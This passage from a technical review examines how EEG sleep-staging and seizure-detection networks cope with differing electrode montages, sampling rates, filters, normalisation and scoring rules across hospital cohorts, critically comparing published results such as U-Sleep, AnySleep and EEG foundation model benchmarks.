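| Derivation | Height relative to C4-M1 | Threshold matching 75 µV at C4-M1 | Variation between patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| F4-M1 | 1.20 | 90 µV | 7.7% |
| C4-M1 | 1.00 | 75 µV | 14.1% |
| Fz-Cz | 0.76 | 57 µV | 12.4% |
| Fpz-E1 | 0.75 | 56 µV | 16.0% |
| Fpz-Cz | 1.09 | No significant difference | 11.5% |
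| Cz-Oz | 1.00 | No significant difference | 9.3% |

A slow wave of 80 µV at F4-M1 would typically measure 80 × 0.76 / 1.20 = 51 µV at Fz-Cz. It would therefore count towards deep sleep in a laboratory that uses F4-M1 but not in one that uses Fz-Cz, even though both follow the manual.

Adjusting the threshold for each derivation corrects for the average difference between derivations, but not for differences between patients. Even after Kemp and colleagues made this correction, the patient with the largest waves at C4-M1 had waves more than twice as high as those of the patient with the smallest. The source of a slow wave has a direction within the head, and in some people Fz and Cz receive nearly equal potentials, so the wave largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The AASM had warned about this at Fz-Cz and suggested C4-M1 and Fpz-E1 as alternatives, but in these patients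 wave height varied more at both than at Fz-Cz. Kemp and colleagues would prefer all laboratories to use the same derivation. Their figures may not hold for people with weak slow waves, because 66 of the 95 patients they recorded dropped out, many because they had too little deep sleep or too many artefacts.

The derivation changes the detector's input signal. It also changes the label, because the scorer judged the height of the waves on a particular channel. Rescaling every channel to a standard size, which the next section covers, can even out the average difference in the input, but it doesn't correct a label that a scorer would have assigned differently while looking at Fz-Cz.

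### Using only the channels that every cohort has

The simplest way to handle different montages is to pick a small set of channels and ignore the rest, as Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman do with their four-channel network. This keeps the training code simple and avoids having to predict how the network would respond to an unfamiliar channel.

Using the same channels in every cohort means dropping cohorts, channels or both. Grieger and colleagues list 21 datasets for ordinary 30-second sleep staging. C4-M1 appears in 16 of them and no other EEG derivation appears in more, so none is common to all 21. The five datasets without C4-M1 are both parts of Sleep-EDF, the healthy Dreem volunteers and the two Montreal cohorts. Accepting C3-M2, the mirror image on the left side, in place of C4-M1 would bring back the Dreem volunteers but not Sleep-EDF, which has no electrode at C3 or C4.

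A network with a fixed small input also has no spare channel if an electrode comes off during the night. The AASM recommends at least three EEG channels for human scorers, over the front, centre and back of the head, and such a network would leave some of them unused at most laboratories that record them.

### Fixed mappings

A developer can convert each montage to the one the network expects instead of discarding channels. Each new channel is usually a weighted sum of the recorded ones, with weights fixed across patients. The conversion is exact for re-referencing. For example, C4-M1 equals C4-Cz minus M1-Cz, so the weights are 1 and −1.

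If the target electrode was never on the head, the mapping can only estimate its signal. A common method, spherical spline interpolation, treats the head as a sphere, fits a smooth surface through the measured potentials and uses it to estimate the potential at the missing position. This requires the electrode positions but no labels or training.

Interpolation adds no new measurements and misses activity confined to the gap between electrodes. It suits a cap with 20 or 60 electrodes much better than a sleep study. An SHHS file, for example, has two unconnected derivations, which provide almost no data for fitting a surface.

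### Running the network on every pair and voting

*U-Sleep* (Perslev et al., 2021) takes exactly one EEG channel and one EOG channel but does not require particular ones. It converts both to 128 measurements a second. A chain of 12 processing blocks shortens the signal while extracting features over longer and longer stretches. A second chain of 12 blocks expands the result back to full length, and a final block averages it over each 30-second epoch to produce a sleep stage. The same network can give a stage every few seconds by averaging over shorter stretches.

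During training, the program picks one EEG and one EOG channel at random from each recording it draws, so the network encounters many combinations. To score a new night, it runs on every available pair and takes the majority vote for each epoch. Six EEG and two EOG channels require 12 runs. Each run takes seconds on an ordinary laptop, according to *U-Sleep*, so scoring a normal sleep study takes little time. Grieger and colleagues needed 166 runs for a recording with 83 EEG and two EOG channels.

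A more basic weakness of voting is that each run uses only one EEG channel. Because only the final outputs are combined, the network cannot use differences between channels, such as a slow wave being large at the front of the head and small at the back. Each EEG-EOG pair also gets an equal vote, however well its electrodes worked. The design does not accommodate recordings without an EOG channel.

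### The accidental test of U-Sleep

Perslev and colleagues meant to train U-Sleep on the derivations that the AASM recommends, but a mistake in the original code paired electrodes at random and produced derivations that no sleep clinic would use. After discovering this mistake, Fiorillo, Monachino and colleagues (2023), in *U-Sleep’s resilience to AASM guidelines*, trained the network once with the random derivations and once with the recommended ones, using 19,578 public recordings. They tested both versions on 8,884 recordings from the university hospital in Bern.

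Both versions averaged an F1 of 72.9%, but the version with random derivations was better at N1 and N3 and worse at wake, N2 and REM. All five differences were statistically significant. The choice of derivation may therefore matter to a clinic that cares about REM sleep in particular.

Fiorillo and colleagues concluded that a network may not need the channels that people need. That seems right for overall staging, but the random pairing probably also gave the network more varied examples to learn from. We cannot tell from the experiment how a network would perform if trained on only one unusual derivation. The scorers had labelled the recordings from their usual montages, so the labels did not depend on the random channels.

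The same study tested whether training data from one hospital with very varied patients could replace data from many cohorts. Bern's patients range in age from infancy to 91 and cover the full spectrum of sleep disorders. The researchers trained U-Sleep on the public cohorts alone, on Bern alone, and on the public cohorts followed by Bern.

| Training data | F1 on public test recordings | F1 on Bern test recordings |
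|---|---|---|
| Public cohorts | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Bern | 69.9% | 77.6% |
| Public cohorts, then Bern | 70.2% | 77.3% |

Bern's variety clearly did not make up for the absence of other centres. Fiorillo and colleagues claim that training on several centres always produces a better model than training on one, but this comparison cannot establish that. The public test recordings come from cohorts that supplied the public model's training data, so each model outperformed the other on data from its own sources. A fair comparison would need a third source that neither model had seen. The last row also shows a risk for hospitals that want to adapt a network to their own patients, because the extra training at Bern lowered the model's score elsewhere by more than six points.

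Finally, the team trained separate networks for different age groups, and also gave a single network the patient's age group as an input. Neither approach did better than simply training one network on everyone, which fits Baumert and colleagues' results.

### Dropping channels in training and weighting the rest

A network can also learn to handle missing channels by training on random subsets of the available channels. The number of channels is drawn at random for each batch of training examples, and that many are then picked at random from each recording. AnySleep uses up to ten channels and draws the number n with a probability proportional to 1/n, so about 34% of batches have a single channel, 17% have two and only 3% have all ten. The network cannot rely on any one channel being present, but much of its training uses less information than it will usually have.

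Random dropping needs a network that accepts any number of channels, and attention provides one. The network first processes each channel separately with the same weights, so every channel yields a set of features in the same format. A small scoring network then gives channel i a score s_i, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

w_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_C))

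The network multiplies each channel's features by that channel's weight and adds the results. If three channels have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third channel is missing, the other two weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the output has the same size as before. The order of the channels doesn't affect the output.

This flexibility also has drawbacks. The network receives no information about which electrodes a channel came from, so it must infer from the signal alone whether it has an eye channel or a brain channel. Because the attention weights are always positive, one attention step can only average channels and cannot subtract one from another, as re-referencing does. Developers reduce this limitation by computing several different averages or by applying attention at several depths of the network.

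Guillot and Thorey (2021), in *RobustSleepNet*, combined attention and random dropping in a small sleep-staging network that makes four weighted mixtures of its input channels. They repeatedly trained it on seven of eight datasets with different montages and tested it on the remaining one. On average, the network reached 97% of the macro F1 that the same design achieved when trained on the test dataset itself.

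The average covers a wide range of results. On the 25 healthy Dreem volunteers, the network trained on the other seven datasets scored 84.4%, compared with 81.6% for the locally trained network, which had very few nights to learn from. The locally trained network did better on MESA (79.2% against 74.9%) and on CAP, an Italian collection with many unusual sleep disorders (71.8% against 64.9%). The 97% also reflects the variety of the training cohorts as much as the attention mechanism, since the experiment changed both compared with earlier networks.

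Guillot and Thorey then removed channels at test time. Without chin EMG, leaving only EEG and EOG, macro F1 fell by about 1% on average. With only one EEG channel, it fell by about 5%, and by about 10% on MESA and MrOS. They used the best-performing EEG channel for this test, so macro F1 might fall further at a clinic that records only a different channel.

### AnySleep

AnySleep, which Grieger and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine*, is the most thorough test of these ideas so far. It keeps U-Sleep's two chains of 12 blocks and inserts 13 attention steps between them, at different depths. Each EEG or EOG channel passes through the first chain separately, and the second chain works on the combined features. The attention steps increase the number of adjustable weights by only 1.4%. AnySleep leaves out chin EMG because it brought no improvement in early experiments.

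Grieger and colleagues used 20,589 overnight recordings from 28 datasets. They trained their model on data from 13 datasets, tested ordinary 30-second staging on eight others (346 recordings), and tested finer time resolution on the remaining seven. They also retrained U-Sleep on the same data, which makes the comparison between the two designs much fairer than comparing published scores.

Both networks were tested on every combination of one or two channels from a set that included an EOG and six EEG electrodes. AnySleep's macro F1 stayed between 0.726 and 0.760 with any two channels, even without an EOG. Its lowest score was 0.710, with a single channel from the back of the head. On a slightly larger group of recordings, the score rose with the number of channels, reaching 0.771 with six EEG channels and one EOG. Most of the benefit thus comes from the second channel, and the next five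 together add about 0.01.

U-Sleep's score fell by 0.160 to 0.203 when the researchers swapped its EEG and EOG inputs. The drop was smaller when a second EEG channel replaced the EOG, especially when that channel was frontal, since frontal channels pick up some eye movement. A careful user would avoid the swap, but channel names vary so much between cohorts that software can easily make it without anyone noticing. AnySleep treats all channels alike, so their order doesn't matter.

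Going by the channel lists, more than half of the 563 recordings in the two-channel test come from datasets that also supplied training data, so these figures are not purely external. A separate comparison, using every available channel, separates internal from external tests. It also includes two variants of AnySleep that combine the channels in a single step, either at the start of the network or at the end.

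| Network | Macro F1, internal | Macro F1, external |
|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, voting over pairs | 0.799 | 0.768 |
| AnySleep | 0.812 | 0.777 |
| Variant that combines channels at the start | 0.787 | 0.752 |
| Variant that combines channels at the end | 0.804 | 0.774 |

With a normal set of channels, AnySleep scores only 0.009 higher than U-Sleep on the external datasets. On several of those datasets, the score varied by about that much between training runs of the same network. Voting therefore works nearly as well as attention when each recording has a proper EEG and EOG, and the main reason to use AnySleep is to handle recordings that lack them. Combining the channels at the start did worst, probably because the network then mixes them before it can extract many useful features from each one.

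AnySleep also handled electrodes absent from its training data. On the two Montreal cohorts, it did about as well with unfamiliar EEG channels as with familiar ones. On 28 healthy people with 83 EEG electrodes, it reached a macro F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for U-Sleep with 166 runs. Its attention weights are hard to interpret because three training runs weighted the channels differently but produced similar scores.

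All of these tests removed channels completely. In a bedroom, an electrode more often works loose and records noise for half the night. Attention might learn to give such a channel a low weight, but choosing random subsets of the recorded channels does not test that directly.

The finer time resolution gave mixed results. Staging in 30-second epochs misses most brief arousals, and only 7.7% of the time that scorers had marked as arousal fell in epochs that AnySleep labelled wake. The share rose to 57.7% when AnySleep assigned a stage about every two seconds. A simple rule that treated short stretches of wake as arousals found about 52% of the scorers' arousals, and about 48% of its detections were correct. U-Sleep found about 50%, so the handling of channels contributes little to this ability. Neither network had been trained on arousal labels.

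Grieger and colleagues also used the rapid changes of stage to identify sleep disorders, with a macro F1 of 0.91 for sleep apnoea, 0.86 for narcolepsy and 0.82 for insomnia. The apnoea score is the highest but the least convincing. All 55 patients came from the Californian Dreem cohort and all 25 healthy controls from the French one, so a classifier could score well by recognising the cohort, just as Zech and colleagues' network could recognise the hospital. The researchers restricted the input to channels that both cohorts share, but that removes only the most obvious clue. The insomnia test had only nine patients. The narcolepsy result is more convincing because it comes from 260 patients and 395 controls across six cohorts.

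### Channel mappings in large pretrained models

The same problem arises on a larger scale with EEG foundation models, because they are trained on many collections with different electrode layouts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 55 such models in *EEG-FM-Compass*. Each has a built-in method for handling channels, and a researcher who applies one to a new montage must decide whether to rely on that method or convert the channels before they reach the model.

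In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice*, Kokate, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared five channel-adaptation methods on five models. One was the model's own built-in method, and another was a learned mapping with weights fitted to the new task's labels. The other three use no labels: spherical spline interpolation, a description of the whole scalp by 25 smooth patterns, and a correction that brings each person's channel statistics to a common standard. Two of the tasks involved imagined movement, and the other three involved clinical EEG events, emotions and depression.

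The researchers compared the learned mapping with the best of the other four options for each of the 25 combinations of model and task. The best alternative matched or beat the learned mapping in 18. This supports the modest claim in the title, but it does not show that fixed mappings are better, because if all five options were equally good, the best of four would beat the fifth by chance in about 20 of 25 cases.

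The individual comparisons support the same conclusion. Kokate and colleagues trained each combination both with the pretrained model frozen and with all its weights trainable, which gives 50 comparisons. The learned mapping performed best in 13, more than any other single option, and seven were ties. Many of the margins were tiny.

In some cases the choice made a large difference. CBraMod, a small model that accepts any set of channels, scored 44.7% on one of the imagined-movement tasks with its built-in method and 32.7% with a learned mapping in front, when the rest of the model was frozen. LUNA also accepts any montage and receives the three-dimensional position of each electrode. Yet an external fixed mapping improved its scores on all five tasks, from 68.0% to 81.9% on depression, so a model can evidently accept a montage without handling it well. BENDR, which expects exactly 20 channels,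 needed a newly trained layer with every option. Kokate and colleagues suggest that a mapping works best when it produces the kind of signal used in pretraining, but this explanation is tentative because their models also differ in training data and method.

A learned mapping has two drawbacks that its accuracy does not reflect. First, its number of weights grows with the montage (converting 64 channels to 20 takes 1,280), so a comparison of frozen models partly measures how well each mapping trained. Second, it needs labelled recordings from the new montage, which a clinic that wants to use a detector straight away does not have. A fixed mapping needs only the electrode positions, but somebody still has to choose which mapping to use, and in this study the best choice changed with the model and the task.

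None of the five tasks was sleep staging, and every model was trained on labelled examples from the same dataset it was tested on. The results therefore show how well a model adapts to a new montage when labels are available, which is an easier problem than the one RobustSleepNet and AnySleep attempted on their held-out cohorts. Pretraining is also not clearly better, since Liu and colleagues tested 12 of the pretrained models on 13 datasets and found that specialist networks trained from scratch remained competitive on many tasks.

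## Filtering, sampling rate and signal amplitude

Two hospitals can store different numbers for the same derivation from the same patient. Their recordings may differ in sampling rate (256 or 100 measurements a second, for example), in whether slow drift has been removed, and in whether the values are in volts or microvolts. Developers try to even out these differences by resampling, filtering and rescaling the signals before feeding them to a network. Each step discards some information, and a badly chosen step can do more harm than the original difference.

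### Sampling rate and the span of a network's filters

Most networks for raw signals are convolutional, meaning they slide short rows of weights, called filters, along the signal. A filter responds strongly wherever the signal resembles its pattern. Each filter spans a fixed number of measurements, so the time it covers depends on the sampling rate. The sleep-staging network of Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman has filters of 100 weights, which cover one second at 100 Hz.

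If one of these filters has learned to respond to a 13 Hz sleep spindle in recordings sampled at 100 Hz, its pattern repeats every 7.7 measurements. At another sampling rate, the same spacing corresponds to a different frequency.

| Sampling rate | Time covered by 100 weights | Frequency that the spindle filter matches |
|---|---|---|
| 64 Hz | 1.56 s | 8.3 Hz |
| 100 Hz | 1.00 s | 13 Hz |
| 200 Hz | 0.50 s | 26 Hz |
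| 256 Hz | 0.39 s | 33 Hz |

At 64 Hz the spindle filter would respond to the alpha rhythm of relaxed wakefulness. This network halves the number of time points after each of its three blocks, so the filters in the second and third blocks should cover two and four seconds. A wrong sampling rate stretches or shrinks the time covered by the filters in all three blocks by the same factor.

Recordings with different sampling rates are usually converted to one rate. *LGFNet* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps recordings at their original 100, 125 or 200 Hz and defines the first processing step in seconds. This step measures the strength of each frequency in two-second windows, which hold 200, 250 or 400 samples, so a 13 Hz spindle appears at 13 Hz whatever the sampling rate. However, the tests split each dataset by subject and give little evidence of how a network trained at 100 Hz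 would perform on recordings at 200 Hz.

### Aliasing

Lowering the sampling rate is risky because a signal sampled at 64 Hz can represent frequencies only up to 32 Hz. When a program keeps fewer measurements, any faster activity reappears at a lower frequency, which is called aliasing.

Mains electricity adds a hum to many recordings, at 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. With 64 measurements a second, measurement number n falls at time n/64, so a 50 Hz hum has the values

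cos(2π × 50n/64) = cos(2πn − 2π × 14n/64) = cos(2π × 14n/64)

The last step works because n is a whole number, and shifting a cosine by whole turns doesn't change it. The right-hand side is a 14 Hz wave. By the same arithmetic, a 60 Hz hum turns into a wave at 64 − 60 = 4 Hz.

Both frequencies can mislead a sleep detector, because 14 Hz lies inside the spindle band and 4 Hz is the lower edge of the theta band, one of the bands that scorers check for arousals. The hum also gets stronger and weaker as the patient moves, so it can imitate brief events. No later filter can separate the false 14 Hz wave from real spindles, because the stored numbers are sums of the two. The only way to prevent this is to remove everything above 32 Hz before lowering the sampling rate.

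### What filters remove

A low-pass filter weakens frequencies above a chosen cut-off, while a high-pass filter weakens those below one, such as the slow drift caused by sweat. A band-pass filter does both, and a notch filter removes a narrow band around the mains frequency.

No filter has a perfectly sharp edge. The simplest kind of high-pass filter multiplies the height of a wave of frequency f by

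gain = 1 / √(1 + (cut-off / f)²)

A slow wave of 80 µV that repeats once a second measures 77 µV after filtering with a cut-off of 0.3 Hz and 72 µV with a cut-off of 0.5 Hz. It would therefore pass the scorers' 75 µV threshold in a laboratory that uses the lower cut-off but not in one that uses the higher. Steeper filters would weaken the wave less, but many shift slow components in time relative to fast ones, which changes the wave's shape.

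### Preparing two cohorts for one detector

Pitkänen and colleagues used these steps together in an arousal detector, which they trained on the American MESA cohort and tested on an Icelandic one. The detector takes as input one EEG derivation, the chin EMG and nasal pressure, which follows the patient's breathing.

| Signal | MESA | Iceland | Both after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG (C4-M1) | 256 Hz | 200 Hz | 0.3–32 Hz, 64 measurements a second |
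| Chin EMG | 256 Hz | 200 Hz | 10–32 Hz, 64 measurements a second |
| Nasal pressure | 32 Hz, nothing above 10 Hz | 200 Hz | 64 measurements a second, but different frequency content |

The researchers correctly filtered the EEG and EMG before lowering the sampling rate. Without the low-pass filter, mains hum would have aliased to 4 Hz in the American recordings and 14 Hz in the Icelandic ones.

The conversion still leaves a small difference between the cohorts. Going from 256 to 64 Hz means keeping every fourth measurement, but going from 200 to 64 Hz requires values between the measurements, which the researchers estimated by drawing a straight line from one measurement to the next. Halfway between two measurements, this makes a 30 Hz wave about 11% too small and a 13 Hz wave about 2% too small. This error probably matters little for arousals.

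The nasal pressure signals differ more. MESA's equipment removed everything above 10 Hz, and the files store only 32 measurements a second. Pitkänen and colleagues raised the rate to 64 Hz, but the added values are averages of their neighbours and restore none of the lost frequencies. They filtered the Icelandic signal to 0.1–32 Hz, so it can still contain faster vibrations, such as those from snoring. A network trained on MESA has been given almost no nasal pressure data above 10 Hz, so its response to those frequencies is hard to predict. Filtering the Icelandic signal at 10 Hz as well would have matched the cohorts more closely, but it would also have discarded real information.

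The common rate also limits the other signals to frequencies up to 32 Hz. This removes much of the chin's muscle activity and some of the fast EEG activity that can mark an arousal.

### What normalisation repairs and hides

Finally, Pitkänen and colleagues normalised each signal over the whole night. If m is the night's mean and s its standard deviation, each measurement x becomes

z = (x − m) / s

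This z-score removes any constant offset or scaling error, such as a file stored in volts instead of microvolts. If an amplifier doubles every voltage, x, m and s all double and z stays the same. The z-score does not correct an inverted channel, a gain that changed during the recording, or a difference in filtering.

Normalisation also removes real differences in amplitude. A scorer can check whether a slow wave exceeds 75 µV, but a network that receives z-scores cannot, because the same z-score may correspond to 40 µV in one patient and 80 µV in another. To measure the EEG power of arousals in physical units, Pitkänen and colleagues had to go back to the unfiltered recordings at 200 Hz.

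The divisor s also depends on how much of the patient's sleep is deep sleep. The median was 8% in MESA and 23% in the Icelandic cohort. If the EEG had a standard deviation of 40 µV in deep sleep and 15 µV otherwise (invented figures), the standard deviation for the whole night would be about 18 µV for a typical MESA sleeper and 23 µV for a typical Icelandic one. Normalisation would then turn the same 30 µV spindle into 1.6 in the first cohort and 1.3 in the second.

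Normalising over a shorter window avoids this but removes more of the differences in amplitude. Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman normalise each 30-second input separately, so an epoch full of large waves and a quiet one end up with about the same overall amplitude. The network then has to distinguish them by the shape of the signal.

Noise can inflate the divisor as well. Mohammadi and Zarei (2026), in *RobustSeiz*, tested four existing seizure detectors on recordings to which they had added known faults. One fault was slow noise, mostly below 1 Hz, of the kind that a drying electrode produces. If the EEG has standard deviation σ_s and the noise σ_n, normalisation multiplies the EEG by an extra factor of

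g = 1 / √(1 + σ_n² / σ_s²)

Noise twice as large as the EEG gives g = 0.45, so a seizure reaches the network at less than half its normal amplitude. With noise of up to 200 µV, sensitivity fell from 0.57 to 0.06 for the detector SeizureTransformer and from 0.58 to 0.03 for EEGNet, a very small network. False alarms fell to 4% of their usual rate, so hospital staff would notice only that there were fewer alarms. The detectors' confidence would not reveal the problem either, because it rose slightly while they were missing nearly every seizure.

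Mohammadi and Zarei suggest filtering before normalising and using an estimate of scale that is less affected by extreme values. Neither would necessarily solve the problem. EEGNet already filters first, with a 0.5 Hz cut-off, yet it lost more sensitivity than SeizureTransformer, which normalises first. Some of the noise between 0.5 and 1 Hz presumably got through. A better estimate of scale would help with brief artefacts but not with noise that lasts the whole recording, as it did in this test. EventNet, which uses raw microvolts, also lost sensitivity, falling from 0.64 to 0.24, so normalisation is not the only cause.

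### An early test on six databases

The six-database comparison by Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman dates from 2021, when few studies had tested a sleep-staging network on more than one or two outside databases. It covered 14 versions of their network and 443 recordings:

- 154 from patients at a hospital in The Hague
- 25 from patients in Dublin with suspected breathing disorders
- 100 drawn at random from SHHS
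- 44 from the temazepam study in Sleep-EDF
- 20 from healthy Belgians
- 100 from patients in Coimbra, Portugal

The versions differed in how much context the network used and in whether the researchers filtered the signals first. The simplest network staged each epoch on its own. Others received three, five or seven epochs as one long input. A third group processed each epoch separately and passed the results to an LSTM (long short-term memory), a component that carries information from one step of a sequence to the next.

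| Network | Average kappa, internal | Average kappa, external |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Five epochs as one input | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Five epochs with an LSTM | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The LSTM raised the internal kappa by 0.06 but the external kappa by only 0.01, so choosing a design on internal results would have meant overestimating its benefit on external data. Simply lengthening the input made the network fit its training recordings better and all other recordings worse.

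The optional filtering had three parts: a notch filter at the mains frequency, a 15 Hz high-pass filter on the chin EMG and, where a heart signal was available, a filter that subtracts traces of the heartbeat from the other channels. With filtering, the average external kappa of the best design fell from 0.54 to 0.47, although the researchers had expected these steps to make the databases more alike. They advised against filtering on balance but noted that the effect was inconsistent.

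Nearly all of the drop involves Dublin, and leaving Dublin out reverses the result. Networks trained on the other databases averaged a kappa of 0.51 on the unfiltered Dublin recordings and 0.07, hardly better than chance, on the filtered ones. The network trained on Dublin also did worse on every other database after filtering.

| Average external kappa, five epochs with an LSTM | Without filters | With filters |
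|---|---|---|
| All six databases | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Other networks tested on Dublin | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Dublin excluded from training and testing | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman could not explain what happened to the Dublin recordings. The filters may have interacted badly with some peculiarity of those files. The internal test did not reveal a problem, since the network trained on filtered Dublin data scored 0.79 on other filtered Dublin recordings, the same as without filters.

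The team also combined the networks, staging each database by majority vote of the five networks trained on the other databases. This raised the average external kappa from 0.54 to 0.63, still well below the internal 0.80. The vote beat the average single network on all six databases, but it beat the best single network on only two and tied with it on one. On the Belgian recordings, the vote scored 0.59, while the Coimbra network alone reached 0.75. But a hospital without labelled recordings of its own cannot know which network is best.

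Voting lets hospitals share their trained networks instead of patients' recordings, but it can't correct an error that most of the networks make. The vote scored 0.05 on the filtered Dublin recordings.

### Tests of pretrained EEG models

EEG foundation models further complicate testing because each comes with the signal preparation its developers used in pretraining. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) lists these settings, which differ greatly between models.

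| Model | Sampling rate | Band-pass | Notch | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BENDR | 256 Hz | None listed | None listed | Rescaled to between −1 and 1 |
| BIOT | 200 Hz | None listed | None listed | Scaled by the 95th percentile |
| CBraMod | 200 Hz | 0.3–75 Hz | 60 Hz | Divided by 100 µV; anything above 100 µV rejected |
| EEGMamba | 200 Hz | 0.3–75 Hz | 50 or 60 Hz | Divided by 100 µV |
| SleepFM | 128 Hz | Low-pass only, 64 Hz | None listed | z-score for each channel |

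Dividing by a fixed 100 µV preserves absolute amplitude, unlike a z-score, but it also preserves any error in the file's units. CBraMod's rejection rule could discard normal deep sleep in children, whose slow waves are often very large. Its 60 Hz notch filter would not remove European mains hum, which is at 50 Hz.

Researchers often run all models on one common version of the data, which might put some at a disadvantage. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested this with 20 pretrained models, comparing each with a copy with random weights. On seven datasets of imagined movement, pretraining raised the average score by 0.032 when the signals were z-scored and limited to 0.5–45 Hz. The gain was 0.033 with a wider band and a notch filter at the local mains frequency, 0.023 when each dataset was divided by a single number to preserve differences in amplitude, and 0.022 with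 both changes. All four gains are small enough to be due to chance. EEGNet scored around 0.4 with every version of the signals, and the pretrained models scored about 0.1. Signal preparation therefore does not explain their weak results, at least for imagined movement. Sleep staging depends more on amplitude and might respond differently.

Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained five foundation models and EEGNet on clean recordings from eight datasets, then added noise to the test recordings or removed channels from them. (A sixth foundation model, BIOT, learned almost none of the tasks.) When the noise was about three times as powerful as the EEG, BrainOmni lost 6.3 percentage points of balanced accuracy and the others lost 11.9 to 20.1.

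BrainOmni, however, lost the most when each channel had a 50% chance of being replaced by zeros, dropping 12.8 points. REVE lost the least, at 6.8 points. When the researchers left the missing channels out of the input, BrainOmni's loss shrank to 2.4 points. Most of its loss had come from the zeros, which the model treats as a real, flat signal, so software that fills in missing channels with zeros can reduce performance more than the missing channels do.

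This affects how to read *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which set random channels to zero for ten pretrained models. Most models fell close to chance when 60% or more of the channels were set to zero. These figures probably exaggerate how badly the models would do with fewer electrodes. BIOT stayed stable with 20% or 40% of channels at zero, but it performed poorly to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose.

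None of these experiments used another hospital's equipment. Artificial faults let researchers isolate one cause at a time, but real cohorts differ in several ways at once. Širca and colleagues left their two sleep datasets out of the damage tests because the datasets have too few channels to remove any at random.

### Heavy filtering or nearly raw signals

Developers disagree about how much to clean a signal before training. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models for Decoding Alzheimer's Disease-Relevant Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes its pipeline as "deliberately minimal", so that differences between models reflect what they have learned, but it still limits the signals to 0.5–45 Hz and resamples them to 200 Hz. EventNet takes unfiltered voltages as input.

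Filtering is meant to remove features of the equipment that a network might otherwise learn or that might cause it to make errors. Mohammadi and Zarei's experiment gives the best evidence, because they added a band-pass filter in front of detectors that were already trained. They used recordings from the Temple corpus and a smaller dataset from Siena, Italy. The table shows the change in F1.

| Detector and test data | Detector's own filter | F1 without extra filter | 0.5–25 Hz | 0.5–40 Hz | 1–40 Hz |
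|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventNet, Temple | None | 0.71 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| EventNet, Siena | None | 0.46 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.13 |
| EEGWaveNet, Temple | Low-pass, 64 Hz | 0.36 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| EEGWaveNet, Siena | Low-pass, 64 Hz | 0.08 | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| SeizureTransformer, Temple | 0.5–120 Hz | 0.62 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.18 |
| EEGNet, Temple | 0.5–40 Hz | 0.57 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.08 |
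| EEGNet, Siena | 0.5–40 Hz | 0.51 | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

EventNet's developers trained it on other patients from the Temple corpus. The extra filter made almost no difference on Temple, but on Siena it closed more than half of the gap between the two datasets. European mains hum explains only part of this, since a 50 Hz notch alone added 0.04. The Siena figures come from 47 seizures in 14 patients, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

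Adding a second band-pass filter mostly hurt the performance of detectors that already had one. The lower cut-off mattered most. SeizureTransformer lost 0.07 whether the extra filter's upper cut-off was 25 or 40 Hz, but 0.18 when its lower cut-off moved from 0.5 to 1 Hz. A hospital could unknowingly cause the same loss if its equipment filters the recordings it exports.

One argument for leaving signals nearly raw is that a network can learn to ignore noise but cannot recover what a filter has removed. Some artefacts are also useful. For example, eye movements contaminate the frontal EEG but help to identify REM sleep. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Brain, Different Prediction*, cite a comparison of 4,800 models in which filtering alone often gave better results than pipelines that also removed artefacts. This advantage might not carry over to new hospitals, because an artefact that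 helps within one cohort may be a shortcut that fails in another.

Hou and colleagues measured how much preprocessing choices affect individual predictions. They varied seven common choices, each with two options, such as a high-pass cut-off of 0.1 or 0.5 Hz and whether to repair bad channels, which gave 2⁷ = 128 pipelines. They trained EEGNet on data from one pipeline, then ran it on the same test recordings processed by all 128.

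In a task with four kinds of imagined movement, changing the pipeline changed an average of 42.4% of the network's answers. The network was right only 37.6% of the time on this task, so many of its answers were close to guesses. In sleep staging, where its accuracy was 85.6%, 9.6% of the answers changed. In a night of 1,000 epochs, 96 epochs, or 48 minutes of sleep, would be given a different stage.

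The high-pass filter had the largest effect on sleep staging. Raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.5 Hz lowered accuracy by an average of 4.8 percentage points. This does not prove that 0.1 Hz is better, because the network was trained on data from a single pipeline and the drop may reflect a mismatch with that pipeline. For a hospital using a finished detector, this mismatch matters more than which cutoff is better in general.

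When Hou and colleagues trained on all 128 versions, the share of changed answers barely moved on two of the three datasets they tried and fell by a tenth on the third. A training method that penalises disagreement between pipelines reduced the share by 18% on average, but it lowered accuracy on the four-movement task by seven points. For now, it is safer for a hospital to copy the developer's signal preparation exactly. It should first check which filters its own equipment has already applied. The EDF header has a field for this, but not every laboratory fills it in.

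## Scoring rules and disagreement between scorers

The labels of two cohorts can still differ after a developer has matched their signals. A detector's score on a new cohort measures how well it agrees with the people who labelled that cohort. Those people may have followed a different manual from the scorers of the training data, or read the same manual differently. A developer can often convert labels from one manual to another, but differences in how scorers read the same manual are harder to correct because scorers rarely write their habits down.

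### Converting the older sleep stages

The Rechtschaffen and Kales (R&K) rules of 1968 divide non-REM sleep into four stages, S1 to S4, whereas the AASM manual has three. According to *A transition-constrained discrete hidden Markov model for automatic sleep staging*, S2, S3 and S4 differ mainly in how much of the epoch consists of slow waves (below 2 Hz and above 75 µV).

| R&K stage | Slow waves in a 30-second epoch | AASM stage |
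|---|---|---|
| S1 | Not a criterion | N1 |
| S2 | Under 6 seconds | N2 |
| S3 | 6 to 15 seconds | N3 |
| S4 | Over 15 seconds | N3 |

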